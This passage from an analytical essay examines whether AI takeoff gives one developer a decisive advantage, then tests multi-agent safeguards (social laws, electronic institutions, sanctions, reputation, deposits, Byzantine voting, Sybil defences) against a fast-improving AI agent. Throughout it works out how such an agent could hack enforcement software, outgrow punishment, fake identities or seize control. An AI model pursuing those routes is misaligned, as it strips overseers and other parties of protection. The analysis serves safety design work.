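|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before emulations, which are scanned human brains running on computers? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
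| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help other AIs? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | A few big ones | Many small ones | Probably Hanson, but hard to call |

The first two questions have little to do with locality. Of the others, the exchange of learned content provoked the most disagreement. The essay points out that engineers routinely reuse parts of trained networks, and that averaging the weights of two related image generators can give a sensible blend of both. Commenters replied that such averaging works only for image generators. They argued that two language models can learn from each other's text but cannot pass on the learned content that produced it,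 and that developers mostly train each new model from scratch.

Hanson's case is stronger on the fourth question. Nearly all leading systems now use the same basic network design, the transformer, so a method that works at one laboratory will usually work at another. This has mostly removed the incompatibility that was Yudkowsky's main reason to expect gains to stay with one developer. Secrecy can still stop gains from spreading. Hanson expected commercial incentives to overcome it, but whether they do depends as much on companies' choices as on the technology.

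The verdict on computing power now seems to favour Hanson too much. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as clever as a person's, and nobody comes close to building frontier AI with so little computing power. But software efficiency has also been growing quickly, and METR was confident that extra training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. It seems that a company needs enormous computing power to compete at all, and that better methods can then put it ahead. This rules out Yudkowsky's small team in a basement, but one of the few companies that can afford the chips might still get far ahead of the rest.

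### The arithmetic of leads

A lead in capability is the lead in time multiplied by the rate of growth. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky, several states run digital copies of human researchers at ten thousand times human speed, and a state that is fifty minutes ahead has almost a year's extra research.

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer three months behind the leader is about 3.5 points behind. If growth were four times faster, at 56 points a year, a three-month lag would put the developer 14 points behind, as far as a year-old frontier model is at the present pace.

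Fourfold growth is at the top of the reported range. In April 2026, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had left their old trend on the index and found a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on which model it treated as the turning point. The higher figure depends heavily on one jump, to Claude Mythos Preview, and the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the old trend. With METR's later estimate of 1.9, a three-month lag comes to a little under 7 points.

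All this assumes that the lag stays at three months as research accelerates, which is true only under some conditions. Suppose the follower starts 3.5 points behind and the leader's growth then rises from 14 to 56 points a year. The table shows where both developers stand six months later.

| Who speeds up | Gap in points | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
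| Both developers, on the same day | 3.5 | About three weeks |
| Each developer, when its own AI reaches the level the leader's had at the start | 14 | Three months |
| Only the leader | 24.5 | 21 months |

These cases differ in who can use the AI that does the research. If the leader sells its best research model as soon as it works, rivals speed up at nearly the same time and the gap barely changes. The gap quadruples if the leader keeps the model to itself, because rivals must first build one as good. It keeps growing only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stops rivals from ever speeding up. Anthropic's staff already use internal models that customers can't buy, so the case where the leader keeps its model to itself is the more realistic description of how an acceleration would begin.

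### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoffs

None of this requires a sudden jump. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued against the view that gradual progress makes one developer's dominance unrealistic. People who hold this view expect something like the Industrial Revolution, in which growth was continuous and inventions spread through trade and theft. They think other projects would always be only slightly weaker than the leader and would form coalitions to hold it back. Kokotajlo says they often cite Christiano.

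His answer uses the same multiplication. If a slow, or "soft", takeoff runs at ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead is worth thirty years of progress at the old rate. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of about four months is worth the same. Kokotajlo argues from history that a thirty-year technological lead can be enough to give one nation-state a decisive strategic advantage. Grace reported that leads of a few months to a few years have been normal between leading technology projects. A developer can also protect its lead by hoarding its innovations.

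The argument is weakest on leakage. Suppose rivals used to learn a secret after three years, but spying, job changes and copying speed up so much that they now learn it in under four months. If research runs ten times faster, the leader is still ahead by only as much progress as before. Kokotajlo accepts that the argument fails if takeoff speeds up leaks tenfold or more. So a slow takeoff gives one developer a decisive advantage only if discoveries speed up much more than their spread does.

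Kokotajlo described the post as an argument by analogy and, at best, one argument among many. After feedback, especially from Christiano, he promised a much improved version. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he said that one of the key arguments had an important flaw, gave a repaired version of it, and revised his overall view. The post is better as a list of the conditions for a local takeoff than as a forecast that they will hold.

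Christiano gave his reasons for expecting a spread-out takeoff in a 2022 exchange with researchers closer to Yudkowsky's view. He thought AI systems would improve AI much as people do, by trying many things in small steps, and that firms could share the results as they share research today. He expected the strongest systems to come from large laboratories. He thought a clever new method might cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. He also thought that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would already be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work. Any leader would then have rich rivals who had much the same technology and had seen it coming. He thought a takeoff that lasted weeks or came from a small team was very unlikely.

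That is a strong reply to the idea of a small, unknown project. It is weaker against Kokotajlo's argument, in which the leader also has rich rivals with similar technology but stays ahead because theirs arrives later. Christiano's point that firms can share improvements helps only if they do share them or the improvements leak.

### How far apart developers are now

Public leads among the top developers are small and brief, and release dates can exaggerate them. Suppose one company's new model scores five points higher than its rival's best released model. At 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress. If the rival releases an equally good model a week later, most of the apparent lead came from releasing first, because the rival can't have done four months of work in a week.

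Models with open weights are further behind. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and alter it. A trailing developer can build on such a model instead of training its own from scratch, which limits how far behind it can fall. But a small gap on general benchmarks could hide a larger one in a skill that matters in a conflict, such as hacking.

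Computing power is much less evenly spread. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than its American rival Nvidia. If Chinese developers still keep close to American ones, methods may be spreading well enough to make up for much of the chip shortage. Benchmarks may also understate the gap between the two countries' developers.

Past experience may be a poor guide here if AI systems come to do the research. Today a laboratory with few chips can still hire excellent researchers. With automated research, the number of chips would also limit how many AI researchers a laboratory could run, so a shortage might put it further behind than it does now.

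These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. METR's staff saw Anthropic's unreleased models, but the public cannot compare them with OpenAI's or Google's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. On the company's own scores, it was roughly eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. A gain of that size had previously taken about half a year. A tie between released models could therefore hide a real lead of several months, and that lead is what matters if developers use their best systems for their own research.

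### From a lead to dominance

A developer well ahead of its nearest rival may still be unable to overcome everyone else combined. Much depends on whether weaker AIs can make up in numbers what they lack in quality. Yudkowsky thought numbers were a poor substitute, arguing that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human and that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a century. Hanson put more weight on what a society has accumulated. He thought ordinary people with civilisation to draw on would outcompete people with better-designed brains who started from nothing in a forest. The question is open for AI, and it affects any plan that relies on many weaker systems to restrain a stronger one.

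A leader also needs factories, energy and weapons, or some way to get them. Yudkowsky himself gave examples in which advanced technology would not be enough to take power. He guessed that the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it would have had no chip factories to make more computers. Even a group that had self-copying machines a week before anyone else would need to design and debug weapons, or some means of surveillance, before it could govern anybody. A week might be far too short unless the designs already existed. If the machines improved gradually, other countries would have cruder versions of them, as well as nuclear missiles.

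Hacking could remove some of these obstacles. Yudkowsky pointed out that a slowly self-improving AI might cross the threshold into rapid growth by acquiring much more hardware, either by spreading across the internet or by renting it with money it had earned. Stolen computers would relieve the hardware shortage that most directly limits automated research, though they would not supply an army. People who defend their networks with open-weight models would have weaker tools than the attacker.

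Governments are another obstacle. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 discussion, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project to a private firm. In Yudkowsky's scenario governments have no time to react. Hanson noted that the AI in this scenario is never visible enough to alarm people while still weak enough for them to destroy. In a slower rise like Kokotajlo's, that period is long, and the leading developer would have to hide its progress, deter an attack or have a government on its side. The developer would also need an AI that obeyed it, because otherwise the advantage would belong to the AI.

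How long a developer keeps its lead depends on how quickly rivals learn what it knows. They can already learn less from publications. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to describe the advance behind Mythos Preview because the details were sensitive, and it later withheld much of METR's evidence.

Employees who change jobs still take ideas with them. Automation could reduce this spread of ideas, because fewer people would understand work done mostly by AI systems, and their knowledge would become outdated faster. If progress were four times as fast as it is now, a six-month gap between employers would leave someone's knowledge as outdated as a two-year gap does today.

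Rivals can also learn from a model by training their own on its answers. They don't need access to its weights, but they must be able to use it, so this works for products but not for models that a developer reserves for its own research. Hanson's argument about revenue is relevant here because a company that sells its best model earns money to buy more chips but also helps its competitors catch up. If the same model could do research worth more than the sales, the company would have a reason to stop selling it. But it would still have to pay for its chips, so withdrawing from the market completely would be expensive.

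Among the ways rivals can catch up, theft is the one that automating research makes more valuable. Ten years ago, a spy who copied a laboratory's notes still needed good researchers to use the ideas in them, but someone who steals the weights of an AI that does research can have the AI do that work. Because the main developers use similar designs, the thief could probably start using the weights quickly. One theft might wipe out most of a lead overnight, though a thief with few chips could run only a few copies and would soon fall behind again.

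Developers' expectations influence how many of these channels stay open. Hanson warned in 2008 that people can bring about a "total tech war" by expecting one, since each side then has reason to share nothing with the other. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen on his middle landscape, where sharing prevents one party from dominating, but he thought that AI had "cliffs", or sudden large jumps in capability. No such jump has appeared in the public record so far. The leading companies have stayed close together while selling their models to the public and using broadly the same methods. Stopping sales of their best models might do more to make takeoff local than any single insight has.

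## Methods from distributed multi-agent systems and what they assume

If one developer pulls far ahead, everyone else will depend on the limits they have already placed on its systems. Computer scientists and economists have spent decades designing such limits for programs with different owners, and can prove that many of them work. Each proof starts from assumptions about the participants, such as which actions they can take, what they could gain by cheating and how much the others can see. A rapid gain in capability can make these assumptions false while the limits are still in force.

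### Social laws

In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, with different members of the department programming their own robots. A single programmer could have controlled them all, but would have had to rewrite the programs whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could also have negotiated whenever two of them were about to collide, but they might have had to do so at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed a middle course. The designers agree in advance on a few rules, together called a social law, and each programmer is free to do anything the rules allow. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they can avoid head-on collisions without communicating.

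To find such a law, a designer needs a description of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take and the goals it may have. The law then forbids certain actions in certain states. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can always plan a way from any important state to any other that works whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. The general problem of finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast for large systems. Shoham and Tennenholtz were not too worried by this, because designers have to solve the problem only once, before the system starts. However, designers have to solve it again if the agents' abilities change.

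The paper works out several laws for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Under the simplest, all the robots follow the same winding loop through every square. They never collide, even without sensors, but a robot may have to travel almost the whole loop to reach an adjacent square. A more flexible law, for robots that can sense others one square away, lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid and lets robots cross junctions in order of arrival. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3*n* steps under this law.

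These guarantees require the robots both to obey the law and to move as the designer expected. On a grid of 100 by 100, the winding loop has 10,000 squares, so 50 evenly spaced robots are 200 squares apart. If one robot becomes twice as fast as the others and keeps following the route, it will hit the robot in front after 200 steps, or after 4,000 steps if it becomes only 5% faster. In both cases the robot goes in the required direction at every step but still collides, because the law was designed for robots moving at equal speeds.

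Designers can allow for differences they know about. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe a version of the law in which lanes have different speeds. If the robots' preferred speeds range from one to three squares per step and there are four lane speeds, no robot has to go more than half a square per step faster or slower than it prefers, except on short stretches. But a robot that learns to travel at thirty squares per step has no suitable lane, and the law gives it no reason to slow down.

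The two authors left open what happens when some agents disobey. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, calls a law stable if an agent can't do better by breaking it while the others obey. He assumes that agents judge each action by its worst possible result. Some situations have no stable law, but more have one if the law can permit several actions than if it must prescribe exactly one, because an agent that breaks the law then can't be sure what the others will do.

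A law that is stable for agents with certain abilities can stop being stable when they become more capable. Suppose obeying always earns an agent 2, while a forbidden action earns 5 or 0 depending on which permitted action the other agent takes. A cautious agent compares the worst outcomes, 2 and 0, and obeys. If it becomes good enough at predicting the other agent's choice, it can break the law whenever doing so will earn 5. It could also discover an action the designer never considered that always earns 10.

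### Electronic institutions

When agents come from many owners, their designers may not want to follow shared rules. In *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) therefore propose software that enforces the rules on every participant. The designer of such a system, which they call an electronic institution, specifies the roles agents can play, the conversations they can have in each role and the obligations that follow from what they say.

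The standard example is a Spanish fish market, which *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck et al., 2012) describes in detail. Sellers deliver fish, buyers register, an auction takes place and the buyers pay. Each of these activities is a "scene" with its own protocol, and an agent can move only to the scenes that are open to its role. For instance, a buyer can't join the auction before it has registered.

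In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built a program that can run any institution written in their notation. Agents never message one another directly. AMELI receives each message and passes it on only if the sender is allowed to say it at that point. In an auction where every bid must be higher than the last, a lower bid never takes effect. Only the institution's own agents can play certain roles, such as the manager who starts the auctions. Before the market opens, a companion tool called ISLANDER checks that agents can't get stuck and can meet every obligation.

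This is a stronger guarantee than a social law gives, because it doesn't depend on what the participants want or on their having similar abilities. A more capable bidder may win more auctions, but it can't bid out of turn. The guarantee depends on all interactions passing through the software. D'Inverno and colleagues make this part of their definition of an electronic institution, in which dialogue is the only way agents can affect one another. They compare it to chess by post, where a move is just a message. Real traders can also make private agreements or break into each other's computers, and AMELI would not detect either.

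The software can block a message that breaks the rules, but it can't force an agent to send one that the rules require. If a buyer wins an auction and doesn't pay, AMELI records the debt, but someone still has to collect it. D'Inverno and colleagues avoid this problem in their fish market by having the auctioneer's announcement of a sale trigger the transfer from the buyer's bank account. This works if the institution controls the account.

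An agent could also attack the software itself. Unlike a clever bid, a successful attack removes the guarantee for every rule at once. Suppose the program has twenty flaws, any one of which would let an agent get around the checks. An agent with a 0.1% chance of finding each flaw has about a 2% chance of finding at least one. If it improves until it has a 10% chance of finding each, its chance of finding at least one rises to about 88%.

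### Mechanism design and the reason to stay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result. The designer starts with the desired result, some knowledge of what participants might want, and a list of what they can do, then chooses how participants' reports or bids determine who gets what and who pays.

A well-known example is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at 80 should bid exactly 80. Bidding higher risks paying more than 80, and bidding lower risks losing the painting when the bidder could have won it for less than 80. Honest bidding is best whatever the others do, so a bidder gains nothing by outthinking them. This is useful when abilities are unequal, because the strongest participant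 has no better strategy within the rules than the weakest.

Where no such rule is available, the designer can add sanctions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) models a sanction *S* as a deduction from the payoff *u* that an agent gets from an action, which leaves the agent with *u* − *S*. No agent gains by being the only one to break the rules if *S* is larger than the most that any agent could otherwise gain by doing so. The institution must be able to detect violations, judge them and impose the sanction.

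The designer therefore has to know the largest possible gain from cheating. If it is 40, a sanction of 50 deters every agent. If one agent then triples what it can gain, to 120, the sanction no longer deters that agent, though it still deters the others. The designer could set a much higher sanction from the start, but a sanction can only take what the agent has and the enforcer can reach.

A second condition is what economists call the participation constraint: an agent stays only as long as it expects to gain at least as much inside the arrangement as outside. People easily overlook this condition in human societies because few can leave the reach of the law. An AI system that could earn, build and defend itself without the other participants would be able to choose whether to stay.

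Becoming more capable gives an agent a reason to leave a coalition only if the value of leaving grows faster than the value of staying. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. A very capable AI might gain from trade with weaker systems for the same reason.

Suppose an agent earns 100 a month inside a market and could earn 20 outside. As its abilities improve, its inside earnings grow by half every month and its potential outside earnings double. For five months it does better by staying. In the sixth month it could earn 1,280 outside and only 1,139 inside. The other participants could pay it the difference of 141 to stay, but a month later the difference would be 851. If its inside earnings also doubled every month, it would never have a reason to leave.

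The comparison with the surgeon assumes that the surgeon won't rob the secretary. For an agent that could stop following the rules, the value of leaving includes anything it could then take from others by force or fraud. If one agent could take the whole market, the gains from trade would no longer be enough to keep it inside.

### Repeated interaction and reputation

Participants who have no court to punish cheats can sometimes punish them by refusing to cooperate in future. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

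Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe how repetition can change this. Suppose both players follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until anyone defects and defecting forever afterwards. The discount factor δ measures how much a player cares about the future, with a payoff in the next round worth δ times the same payoff now. A player who always cooperates gets 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation pays if

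3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a slightly smaller reward of 4 for defecting, and the same calculation then gives a threshold of one third.

A patient player's discount factor of 0.9 is well above either threshold, but the calculation assumes that the other player will always be able to punish it. Suppose that in each round the patient player has a probability *q* of becoming so capable that punishment no longer affects it. Its earnings after that won't depend on whether it cheated earlier, so only the rounds before then can influence its choice now. This has the same effect as lowering its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − *q*). Cooperation fails when that product drops below 0.5, which happens when *q* is above about 44%.

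That is a high chance, so this method can tolerate quite rapid growth if the players meet often. An agent with a 60% chance of outgrowing punishment in any month will cheat if it meets its partner once a month, because the product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the two meet four times a month, and the monthly discounting and risk are spread evenly over those meetings, the product for each meeting is about 0.77. The agent will cooperate, because if it cheated, it would probably face several rounds of punishment before it outgrew them.

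The result is different if both players know exactly when the agent will escape. The agent has no reason to cooperate in the last round before that date, because nobody will be able to punish it afterwards. Its partner expects this and defects as well. In the second-to-last round there is then no future cooperation to protect, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

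An agent can also outgrow punishment gradually. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no chance of a sudden escape, it cooperates as long as it would earn less than about 2.78 per round when shunned, compared with 3 from cooperating. An agent that has learned to earn nearly as much alone will therefore cheat, even though it still earns slightly more with a partner. It will also cheat if the one-time reward for cheating rises from 5 to more than 21. A single theft that gives it control of everything its partner owns could easily be worth more than that.

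Some moves also prevent any further rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example of a game that isn't repeated, and the seizure of a decisive strategic advantage would be another. An agent could build a perfect record over thousands of small transactions and still have nothing to lose by cheating in the last one.

Reputation allows players who were not the victims of a defection to punish it too. In a model that Moon and Conitzer published in 2015, players on a social network learn from their neighbours who has defected and may stop cooperating with that player. This gives players more reason to cooperate, but the protection can disappear suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that in experiments with the model, as its parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation went from everybody to nobody. If real systems behave in the same way, years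 of good conduct will be poor evidence of how close they are to a collapse.

Even where cooperation is possible, repetition doesn't ensure that it happens. The folk theorem shows that very many patterns of behaviour can be stable among patient players, including ones that are bad for everybody, such as always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players still need some way to settle on a good pattern, and a powerful player may be able to insist on one that mainly benefits itself.

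### Deposits

With a deposit, each participant hands over something valuable before it starts and loses it if the others catch it cheating. The others can then punish the cheat without having to find it later or deal with it again.

How large the deposit must be depends on how often cheating is discovered. Suppose that cheating gains *G*, that the checkers catch it with probability *p*, and that a cheat who is caught loses both the gain and the deposit *D*. The cheat expects to gain (1 − *p*)*G* and to lose *pD*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

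*D* > *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If a cheat who is caught keeps the gain *G* and loses only the deposit *D*, *D* has to exceed *G*/*p* to deter cheating. The condition from Pierucci and colleagues is the special case in which *p* is 1, meaning that every violation leads to a sanction. When detection is uncertain, the deposit has to be larger.

| Chance of catching a cheat who gains 100 | Smallest deposit if the cheat loses the gain | Smallest deposit if the cheat keeps the gain | Average loss to an honest agent if 1 accusation-free deal in 1,000 wrongly costs it the smaller deposit |
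|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 9.90 |

Designers can't demand an enormous deposit from everyone, because checkers make mistakes and honest participants lose money as a result (last column). At a 1% detection rate, an honest agent that makes a profit of 5 on each deal would lose almost twice that to false accusations and would do better to leave. It would also have 9,900 tied up in the deposit. The participation constraint therefore sets a maximum deposit, while poor detection raises the minimum.

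A more capable agent can hide its cheating better, which lowers *p*, and it may find more valuable ways to cheat, which raises *G*. Greater speed alone can also make the deposit too small. If checkers inspect an agent once a day, and it becomes able to commit a thousand frauds worth 100 each between inspections instead of one, it can gain 100,000 while its deposit was set for a gain of 100. Limiting the number of deals per deposit would help, provided that the agent couldn't trade anywhere else.

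Designers can also ask for more than the minimum deposit. With *G* at 100 and *p* at 50%, a deposit of 1,000 is ten times the minimum, and it would still deter cheating if *p* fell to just above one in eleven. How long this margin lasts depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose that every time an agent's capability doubles, its possible gain from cheating also doubles and the odds of catching it, *p*/(1 − *p*), fall by half. The minimum deposit then quadruples with each doubling, so a tenfold margin lasts for about 1.7 doublings. That gives designers about 20 months to notice and raise the deposit if capability doubles every year, or seven weeks if it doubles every month.

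All this assumes that the agent can't take the deposit back by force and still cares about losing it. An agent that can break into the account where the others hold its deposit effectively has nothing at stake. An agent that expects to control most of the economy by next year may not care much about losing 9,900.

### Voting among participants that may be faulty

Engineers use voting to get a reliable answer from unreliable parts. Several computers calculate the same result, and the system acts on the majority's answer. This becomes difficult when a faulty computer sends conflicting answers to the others. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease pictured the computers as generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. A failure in which a component may do anything, including sending false messages,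 is now usually called a "Byzantine" fault.

In the Byzantine generals problem, one general commands and the others are lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. Three generals can't achieve this if one may be a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports having heard "retreat". One of them is a traitor, but the lieutenant can't tell which. Because the commander may be loyal, the lieutenant must attack. By the same reasoning, the other lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells it to. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them opposite orders.

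Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two has two honest reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports. In general, reaching agreement despite *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants, so ten participants can tolerate three traitors but not four.

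This method assumes unusually little about the faulty participants, which may be arbitrarily clever and may conspire with one another. However capable it becomes, a single faulty participant can't break an agreement among four as long as the theorem's conditions on the other participants and the messages between them hold. Every message from a loyal participant must arrive unaltered, the receiver must know who sent it, and participants must be able to tell when a message is missing.

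A traitor that gains new abilities can attack these conditions. In a group of ten, it could take control of three other participants, making four faulty in total. It could also cut loyal participants' communication lines, which would make them look faulty because, as Lamport and colleagues show, the other participants can't distinguish a failed line from a failed computer in this method. Participants need a time limit to detect missing messages, so a traitor that could delay loyal participants' messages past that limit would also make them look faulty.

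Signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors, as long as nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed. Even a group of three can then cope with one traitor, because a commander who signs two different orders gives both lieutenants proof of treachery. Simple arithmetic makes a forged signature extremely unlikely when faults are random, but Lamport and colleagues say that a "malicious intelligence" makes designing signatures a problem of cryptography. The guarantee then depends on the most capable participant being unable to break the code or steal a key.

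This kind of security can require many messages. The method without signatures can take 6 messages for four participants and one traitor, 120 for seven and two, and 3,024 for ten and three. Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. If a broken radar shows missiles that aren't there, the method ensures that all the working computers act on the same false reading. Similarly, a very persuasive agent could give every loyal participant the same misleading evidence, and they would validly agree to do what it wanted.

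### Cheap copies and false identities

Voting also requires the participants to fail independently. Suppose seven different systems each have an independent 5% chance of failing on a given question. The vote can tolerate two failures, and the chance of three or more is about 0.4%. If all seven are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they fail together 5% of the time. Using thirteen different systems would reduce the risk to about 0.03%, but with thirteen copies it would still be 5%. Copies are much cheaper than independently designed systems, so developers may add voters that make a system look more secure without making it safer.

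One participant can also pretend to be many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that this can defeat systems that rely on redundancy, because a hostile participant with enough identities can control a large share of the votes. It proves that such attacks are always possible without a logically central authority to certify identities, except under extreme assumptions, such as all participants having roughly equal resources.

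Rapid growth by one participant makes that assumption false. Suppose a network has 100 participants with one unit of computing power each, and it limits false identities by giving one vote per unit. It can tolerate up to 33 faulty votes. If one participant grows to 50 units while the others stay the same, it holds 50 of the 149 votes, and the network can tolerate only 49 faulty votes. The participant can therefore break the guarantee with about a third of the total computing power, without needing a majority. It would reach 50 units in less than six months if its computing power doubled every month, or in less than six years if it doubled every year.

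False names weaken other methods too. An agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name with no record, and a shunned agent can use a new name to keep trading with those who shunned it. The others could treat every newcomer with suspicion, but that would hurt honest newcomers. Deposits are less vulnerable because an agent must pay a separate one for each name, so a hundred identities cost a hundred times as much as one. A very rich agent might still be able to afford them.

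*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it reviewed either proposed trusted certification or described the problem without offering a solution. The rest used one of nine other strategies. According to the survey, certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate.

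A decentralised network may still need a central authority to certify who counts as a member, and a very capable agent could concentrate on deceiving that authority. Certification also doesn't prevent shared flaws, because a hundred companies with genuine certificates could all run the same model.

### What kind of gain defeats each method

Designers often combine these methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. This helps less if the same change defeats several of them. An agent that no longer needs its partners has little reason to fear a bad reputation, a fine or exclusion, so all three would stop working at about the same time. Voting and electronic institutions don't depend on the agent's wish to stay, but an agent skilled at hacking could break both. A combination is most useful if its methods fail under different kinds of capability gain.

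| Method | What the guarantee assumes | Gain that defeats it | Gap it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social laws | Agents obey, and the designer knows what they can do | New speeds or actions that the law did not allow for | Known differences, such as speeds with their own lanes |
| Electronic institutions | Every interaction passes through software that no agent can break | Hacking, or ways to act outside the software | Any difference in skill at the permitted moves |
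| Mechanism design | The designer knows the possible gains from cheating, and agents do better by staying | Much larger gains from cheating, or outside earnings that overtake inside ones | Large differences in skill, while the strongest agent still gains from trade |
| Repeated interaction and reputation | Agents expect to meet again, keep the same names and remain open to punishment | Independence from partners, or one move that ends the game | In the example, up to a 44% chance per round of outgrowing punishment |
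| Deposits | Checkers catch enough cheating, and the agent can't recover its deposit | Cheating that is faster, more profitable or harder to detect | Growth within the margin, if designers raise the deposit in time |
| Fault-tolerant voting | Fewer than a third of participants are faulty, and honest messages arrive | Control of other participants, many false names, or a flaw that copies share | One traitor of any intelligence among four, if it can't interfere with the others |

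## Markets and institutions for populations of AI agents

Engineers devised these methods for collections of agents that already existed. Several AI researchers think that advanced AI may arrive as a collection of agents that can do together what none of them could do alone. If so, rules for groups will be a central part of alignment. A better way of organising agents could also produce a rapid capability gain without any new model.

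### Capability that belongs to a group

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made an early version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, people get superhuman results from a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task. A translation service, for example, can produce good translations without having plans of its own about the world. Developing new services is itself a service, so AI can speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. The model is therefore compatible with very fast progress, as long as it doesn't all happen inside one agent. It is most vulnerable to competition from general agents. If one agent can do a job more cheaply than a chain of services, perhaps because nothing gets lost in handovers, customers will choose the agent.

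The AI researcher Richard Ngo started from general agents instead. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), he argued that even a developer who trained only one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task people routinely do, would want to run many copies and let them share what they learned. He compared the copies to humans, who were not clever enough individually to take over the world from chimpanzees but did so because millions of them built on one another's knowledge.

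*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) develops the hypothesis of patchwork AGI, in which a network of agents that are each less than general together forms an AGI. The paper's example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and passes parts of it on. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines their work into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

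They expect a patchwork mainly for economic reasons. A frontier model costs too much for most everyday tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents, and common communication standards let those agents find and hire one another. They also point to gaps in what single models can do. When they wrote the paper, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that take a day or more, which weakens this second argument, but the argument from cost still applies.

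A patchwork of agents might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that none of their members can solve alone. The change could be gradual or sudden. For example, a better orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to agents, could raise the whole network's ability at once.

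### When a group beats a single agent

Many reported advantages of groups of agents come from unfair comparisons. Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make about ten calls to a model, while a single agent makes one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this problem. In one, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were correct 71.5% of the time. But the most common of five separate answers, produced without debate, was correct 74.7% of the time. Across the audited studies, groups scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single agents that had repeated tries or a comparable budget.

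The paper includes a simple model of how discussion can make a group less accurate. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, while 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%. The rates would probably change with better agents, but the model shows why discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

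*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a comparison of 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, all with the same tools and computing budget. Once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right, adding agents tended to lower the score.

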